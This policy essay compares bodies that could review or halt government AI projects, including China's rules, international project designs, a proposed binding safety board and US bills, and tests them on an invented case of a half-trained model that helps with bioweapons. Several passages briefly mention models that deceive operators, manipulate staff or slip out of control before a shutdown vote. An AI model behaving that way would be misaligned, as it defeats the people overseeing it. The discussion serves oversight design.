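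Britain has one internal reviewer that can stop dangerous military activity, the Defence Safety Authority. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and an outside adviser had supported it. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The Ministry of Defence created a separate aviation regulator in 2010 and brought it into the wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015.

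The authority's regulators can prohibit an unsafe activity, and they do not run the programmes they check. They still work for the ministry, so a minister who wanted a weapon badly enough could pressure them. Their rules are also organised around physical hazards such as aircraft, ships, explosives and reactors. The regulators could probably examine software that flies a drone, but a language model that recommends targets would be harder to fit into these categories. The Nimrod case is also a warning for AI, because a reviewer could easily make the same assumption about a model with a clean record in ordinary use.

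### Registration and state support in China

China's national and local governments invest heavily in AI developers. In early 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That March, funds backed by the city of Hangzhou joined an investment of more than 1 billion yuan in Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The company developed GLM-5.2, a model that CAISI tested.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, is the country's main reviewer of public AI services. It has a financial link to at least one company it regulates. In 2021, state investors, including a fund that the administration controls, took a 1% stake in an important subsidiary of ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers, and gained the right to name a director.

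Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The developer, or a tester it hires, tests the model with a set of questions, and officials check the results. A technical standard published in February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was meant to refuse. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

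This gives Chinese officials more authority over a public launch than any American tester has. But the standard mostly covers forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a state laboratory's internal model.

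Some state-backed Chinese scientists study catastrophic risks from AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing these risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, and has tested models for dangerous capabilities. It also builds its own models, so its tests of them are not independent, a problem shared by the safety teams in the Genesis Mission. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of existing bodies with no known power to halt a project.

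Much less is public about military AI. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces and sets their rules for testing equipment. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military tenders mentioned models from DeepSeek, which suggests that the army, like the Pentagon, adapts commercial products. Public sources do not show whether anyone outside a military programme reviews its AI, whether reviewers may run the models themselves, or whether a review has ever stopped anything. The same is true of secret work at state laboratories.

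Outsiders could not tell a strict secret review from no review. Americans learned something about the Minab inquiry because officials talked to reporters, but a Chinese official who leaked a comparable finding would run a much greater risk of prison, as would any journalist who published it.

### Review by other states

A government could also let other governments review its AI projects. British and American testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, but that assessment did not give either government access to the other's projects.

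Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would set safeguards and eventually inspect data centres. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, including its mandate to spread the benefits of a technology and guard against its dangers. The nuclear agency has a serious gap, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France decide which civilian sites to offer for inspection, while states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. An AI agency with the same exception would miss the military projects of the most powerful states.

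Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He ranks it against private and purely national projects, where 1 is best.

| Quality | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
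| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He argues that safety would benefit because several governments would share the decisions and feel less pressure to race. Reviewers would also be more independent. For example, a Dutch official could object to a training run without fearing that the American President would dismiss her, and as a partner she would already have the right to be on site.

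Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes such a project in detail, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would in effect accept foreign review of their national projects, because they would agree to get the international project's approval before training models above 10²⁷ calculations and to allow checks that their own models could do little to automate AI research.

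The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, as these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, although training would have to follow a safety policy approved with two-thirds of the votes. The partners would therefore have more control over deployment than over training, even though some of the worst dangers could arise before deployment.

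Two technical measures would strengthen their position. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret such as an encryption key into pieces so that, for example, any six of nine recover it but any five reveal nothing. This protects the model best while it is in storage. Once members combine enough pieces to run it, the computers running it hold usable weights, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy them. Forethought would put half of the computing power in the United States and concedes that the US government might not accept the switches.

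Each partner that can inspect the project makes it harder to keep secret, because a spy can steal it from that partner too. During the Manhattan Project, the United States and Britain agreed in the 1943 Quebec Agreement not to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain formally consented in July 1945. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was passing designs to the Soviet Union. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 without ever having used it to block an attack.

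Shared decisions can also be slow. Belfield points to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and which became notorious for delays and rising costs. Delay before deployment may give testers useful time, but if members had to vote to shut down a misbehaving model, they could lose control of it before the vote was complete. Letting any member shut the model down alone would avoid that delay, but a member could then threaten to do so in an unrelated trade dispute.

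Forethought favours an international project only tentatively and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. A coalition may be harder for one leader to capture than a national project, but this one would have a near-monopoly on the most powerful AI, and most of the world's people would have little say in it. The partners would also share its profits, so a Dutch official who voted to hold back a model would cost her own treasury money, even if she might be safe from retaliation by the American President.

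## Proposed review bodies, tried on one example

An international AI project would need several governments to agree, but Congress alone could create a stronger reviewer for American projects. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about a hypothetical centralized AGI project, gives the fullest design. She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but if it does, she wants the project's leaders to stay willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do so safely.

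### A board with the power to refuse

The centre of her design is a board of civilian technical experts whose decisions would bind the project by law. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as contractors who work on site. The people building a model would have to present a safety case to the board at four checkpoints:

1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data
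2. after pre-training and before post-training, which shapes how the model behaves and improves it at particular tasks
3. before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The board would need a supermajority to let a model past any of these points. A simple majority would be enough for minor, reversible decisions, such as adopting a new testing method. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the supermajority should be. If a five-member board required four votes, any two members could hold a model back.

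The builders would therefore have to show that the next step was safe before taking it, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

She took most of the parts from existing institutions and changed them to suit AI.

| Part of the design | Where it comes from | What she changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Appointment rules of the DNFSB and the NRC | Members must understand catastrophic AI risks, and the project must obey their safety decisions |
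| Safety cases | The NRC's standards for reactors | Builders need approval at several stages of a single model's development |
| Emergency pause | Toyota factories, where any worker can stop the production line | Longer pauses need approval from more senior people |
| Special inspector general | The offices Congress created for the 2008 bank rescue and the reconstruction of Afghanistan | Staff would examine technical safety methods as well as compliance |
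| Risk-monitoring team | A 1983 National Research Council report on managing hazards such as chemicals | Different people would estimate risks and decide what to do about them |
| Staff dissent | The NRC's process for differing professional opinions | The project's own auditors could hear the cases, and contractors' staff could bring them |

The Manhattan Project gave its scientists much less power. In 1945 its Interim Committee, which advised the President on nuclear energy, heard from a panel of four physicists who were not full members and whose advice it could ignore. Many of the project's other scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan, and some sent reports and petitions. The DNFSB's experts are full members, but the Energy Secretary can reject their recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could refuse permission, much as the NRC can refuse a reactor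 licence.

She also goes further than the 1983 report by proposing separate staff for estimating a risk and managing it. The report recommended that officials distinguish between the two tasks, but it did not recommend separate staff, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that danger and suggests weekly meetings to reduce it. She thinks people under pressure to beat a foreign rival are too likely to underestimate a risk if they also decide whether to accept it.

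### Other possible reviewers

A cheaper option is to give CAISI a wider mandate. Congress could establish it in law, as Representative Obernolte proposes, and add a right to test any government model before an agency relies on it. Common Dreams describes a more modest bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have CAISI's parent body, NIST, publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents. CAISI has skilled testers and doesn't belong to the Pentagon or the Energy Department. But it would need a new legal power to stop another department's work, and the Commerce Secretary could still overrule it.

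Congress could also do more of the reviewing itself. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests a small Joint Select Committee on AGI, with members from both chambers, that might last two years. It could subpoena the heads of AI laboratories, handle classified information and hire staff who specialise in AGI. Marsh argues that the existing science and commerce committees are too large and overburdened for this, and that a group of legislators with varied views helps protect against concentrated power.

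The committee could appoint a permanent panel of scientists with security clearances. They would work for Congress, so the President could not dismiss them. But they could only report what they found, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop a training run.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would arrange independent third-party assessments. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would also propose oversight options, "including potential nationalization". Under the bill, the department would be testing private models, building its own and advising on whether the government should take over private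 developers. The bill as introduced defines a covered developer as "a person" that designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, which seems to describe companies better than agencies.

All these bodies would look mainly for dangerous models, but an official could also misuse a model that worked perfectly, for example to track political opponents. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* summarises the protections that Amodei proposed in June 2026, including limits on autonomous weapons inside the country, restrictions on data brokers, safeguards on the government's own use of AI, and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. Hastings-Woodhouse's plans for responding to a power grab inside an AGI project might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

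### Whether the leading proposals would bind the government

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, firms would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Requiring approval before public release would do little to control a secret government model.

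Another part of the bill would reach further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even internally. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban on superintelligence to any "person or entity" but does not mention government projects.

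Courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on that presumption when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could use certain procedures to challenge a patent. But in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), it held that a law forbidding any person to intercept and disclose certain communications applied to federal agents. Congress could avoid the argument by naming federal agencies in the bill.

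Contractors are a simpler case, because a company or university is clearly a legal person. The ban could reach most of the national laboratories through the contractors that run them, although the contractors would probably argue that they were following the government's orders. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, the President could fire the new department's Secretary, who might have to confront the Secretary of War over a project the President wanted.

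*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside developers, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the general pace of progress. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

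Amodei's outline is aimed at companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes it as regulation for "all frontier AI companies" and says it was received coldly outside Anthropic. A law based on it might cover a company that trained a model for the government, unless Congress exempted national security work. The law probably wouldn't cover the agency that ordered the model unless Congress extended it to agencies.

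The penalties would also need to change. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to "block or deter" deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's framework would also impose fines linked to a developer's global revenue (Quartz, 2026). If the Energy Department paid such a fine, the money would only move from one part of the government to another.

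### An invented case: a dangerous finding halfway through training

In this invented case, a university runs a national laboratory that is training a classified model to help doctors identify and treat unfamiliar diseases after a biological attack. An AI company supplies some of the engineers. The laboratory expects pre-training to take 90 days on 20,000 chips. On day 45, a biologist from the laboratory and an engineer from the company test a saved copy of the half-trained model. They find that it gives serious help with a biological weapon because it can correct mistakes that would normally stop someone without specialist training.

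At present, they would have to tell their managers, and an official would have to decide whether the model's answers were classified. The laboratory would probably inform the Energy Department office that pays for the work. But no federal law specifically requires anyone to report that a model in training has become dangerous. The department designed its accident reporting for events such as fires and injuries. The criminal law on biological weapons covers agents, toxins and delivery systems, so merely having the model would probably not be an offence. If the work counted as an intelligence activity, the sponsor would also have to inform the intelligence committees.

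Both could also choose to tell an inspector general or someone in Congress with the right clearance. The Energy Department has a process for differing professional opinions, which the biologist might be able to use. But according to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government's Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. CAISI could check the finding if the department invited it to. The DNFSB would have no role, because the model does not affect a nuclear facility.

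The laboratory's director, the department's managers, the Energy Secretary and the President could all halt the run. A contracting officer can usually order a contractor to stop work for up to 90 days. All of these people work for the project or its sponsor. The company could withdraw its engineers, but that might breach its contract, and the laboratory might manage without them. Workplace safety rules let staff refuse tasks that put them in immediate physical danger, but this run doesn't endanger the biologist more than anyone else.

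A conscientious manager might let the run continue. The model is supposed to help defend against biological attacks, so it needs to know something about them, and the finished version may be much better at suggesting treatments. The manager limits access to 12 people and orders another test in 30 days. By then it is day 75 and the run is nearly over. Letting the run continue may have been the right decision, but nobody outside the department has examined it.

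Now suppose Congress has applied Hastings-Woodhouse's design to this laboratory. It would have to do so explicitly, because she wrote the design for a single AGI project and this model is more specialised. The engineer asks the duty officer to stop the run and needs no one else's permission. The officer has had no contact with the model while on duty, so the model has had no chance to manipulate him.

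Within an hour, the engineer sends written reasons to the auditors and the risk-monitoring team. If they find the warning credible, it reaches the board and a senior official several hours later. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could use the power to pause work to sabotage the project. Her main safeguard is to require a more senior person's approval for any pause longer than an hour. A stricter version would let staff only request a pause, but a model might then do harm while managers considered the request.

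The laboratory would lose time but very little of its work, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume from one of them. If each chip costs $2 an hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day, or about $29 million for a 30-day pause. The laboratory could reduce the loss by lending the chips to other projects.

Stopping the run would leave saved copies that can already help someone build a weapon, so the laboratory would first have to secure them. To resume training, the builders would need to present a new safety case. They might go back to an earlier copy, remove some of the biology from the remaining training data and test whether the ability returned. Or they might argue that the ability was acceptable in a model that only 12 vetted people could use on an isolated network. The risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of theft or misuse under each plan.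 If two of the board's five members still had serious doubts, the run would stay stopped.

The design also has a gap, because none of the four checkpoints falls in the middle of pre-training. The pause therefore depends on someone testing an unfinished model and recognising the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate rules, which require reports at set intervals and increases in computing power, would make such a test more likely. Without them, the board might not have learned of the problem until day 90.

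The other proposals would produce different results. With a wider mandate, CAISI might repeat the test within days, but the run would continue unless the law required CAISI's approval. Marsh's committee could question the laboratory's director in a closed hearing if someone told it about the finding. Under Amodei's outline, an outside evaluator might work among the company's engineers, but the power to block training would stay with the government, which in this case is paying for the run.

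The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be the harshest. The ability to help design biological weapons is one of its precursor traits, so the university and the company could be breaking the law if they kept training the model or even kept a copy. They might need that copy to learn how to remove the ability. But under the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests it could allow some of this work.

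### Finding the experts and keeping them in office

A centralized AGI project might employ many or even most of the researchers now at AI companies, which would leave few people to judge it. Hastings-Woodhouse would look for board members at CAISI, at non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and among defence testing specialists. She does not think a long publication record in machine learning would be enough, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts saw the risks differently from those who did not.

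A board that had never thought about loss of control would be a poor judge of a safety case. Critics could fairly object that choosing members who know these ideas means choosing people who are already worried. The Senate could therefore look for candidates who understand the arguments but disagree with one another about how likely a catastrophe is.

Pay is another difficulty. Marsh warns that federal salaries are low even compared with those at AI non-profits, and that burdensome management and senior leaders who do not think clearly about AGI put off good candidates. Agencies could borrow people from universities and non-profits, which would keep paying most of their salaries, or build a reserve of AI specialists under the Defense Production Act. Borrowed staff may have conflicts of interest, but a board of five with a few dozen staff would need far fewer people than the project itself.

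Keeping the members in office may be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse finished her design nine months before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. She modelled appointments on the NRC, whose members the President can now probably dismiss at will. Requiring a quorum to approve runs would still make dismissals less useful.

A president might order the laboratory to continue without approval. Congress could guard against this by cutting off money for unapproved runs and making it a crime for a contractor to carry one out. The president could pardon the contractor's staff, but their lawyers would probably advise them not to count on a pardon. These measures would work less well on a project staffed entirely by federal employees and kept secret from Congress.

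### Delay during a race

Amodei wants companies to slow down but opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A board that could stop the leading American project would add to this worry. If a rival were two months behind, a 30-day pause would use up half the lead.

Hastings-Woodhouse replies that governments are bad at judging such leads. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious. She thinks Western observers have also sometimes overestimated Chinese AI. She would therefore have a separate office estimate foreign progress, so that the builders could not exaggerate it to win permission for a risky step. Even this office might be badly wrong, since Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead among their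 open research questions.

A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. Marsh describes a strategy in which the United States gets at least a year ahead and then spends that time on safety research, although Marsh would much prefer an agreement with China. If the board stopped the project because of a serious danger, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government tell China, offer evidence of the danger, verifiable by China if possible, and seek a treaty. China might not believe the evidence, or might use the time to catch up.

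How much a delay matters depends on the model. In the invented case, a rival would gain little from a one-month delay to a specialised medical model. The objection is much stronger for a model that could automate AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. But such a model would also be the most dangerous kind if it could not be controlled, even if it were finished before a rival's.

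### Thresholds that nobody can yet measure

The board would need to know how much risk was too much. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the NRC expects a reactor design to keep large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for models that deceive their operators, and forecasters disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so the risk-monitoring team's first estimates might be little better than guesses.

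Legislators face the same problem when they write definitions. Reason notes that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do this, so the ban might apply to existing frontier models. OpenAI's plan for regulating frontier AI has a related weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that policymakers would still have to build much of what the plan depends on, including threshold definitions and institutions to assess models. The plan's evaluator could not block a deployment either.

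Hastings-Woodhouse would set two thresholds for each danger. Staff would report a capability when it reached the lower one, and the project would pause at the higher one. The lower threshold would sit well below the higher to leave room for error. The project would also develop tests of whether a model could guide an amateur through a whole attack, instead of relying on easier questions about separate steps. In the invented case, such a test might take months, so the board would have to act on the biologist's earlier, less certain result.

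She accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so under her rules the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will see this as effectively a ban. She answers that builders who can't show that such a powerful system is safe should not have permission to build it. A less demanding board could approve small steps on weaker evidence, but it might then approve many of them without ever requiring a real safety case.

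### A board that gathers power

A board that can stop the country's most powerful AI project has a lot of power itself. Its members could demand favours for their votes or insist that the project use the safety methods they happen to prefer. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but also warns against overly broad regulatory power.

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety. The board could halt a project but could not decide how the country used AI against its rivals or negotiated with them. In the invented case, it could decide whether the laboratory had secured the model well enough, but not whether the United States should want a biodefence model. She admits that the two kinds of decision overlap, since a board member who fears a foreign rival may accept more risk without noticing.

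Congress could further reduce the danger by giving board members fixed, nonrenewable terms and requiring them to record their reasons for every refusal. Congressional staff with security clearances could read any classified reasons. The inspector general could investigate the board as well as the project. If the board could not start a training run, choose a model's tasks or use the model, its members would find it much harder to seize power with AI than the project's leaders would.

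The same limits would make it hard for the board to stop officials from misusing a model. It could refuse to connect an unreliable model to a police database, but if the model worked well, the board might have no technical reason to object to its use for mass surveillance. Congress would need to pass separate restrictions on surveillance and the use of force, and give courts or another body the power to enforce them.
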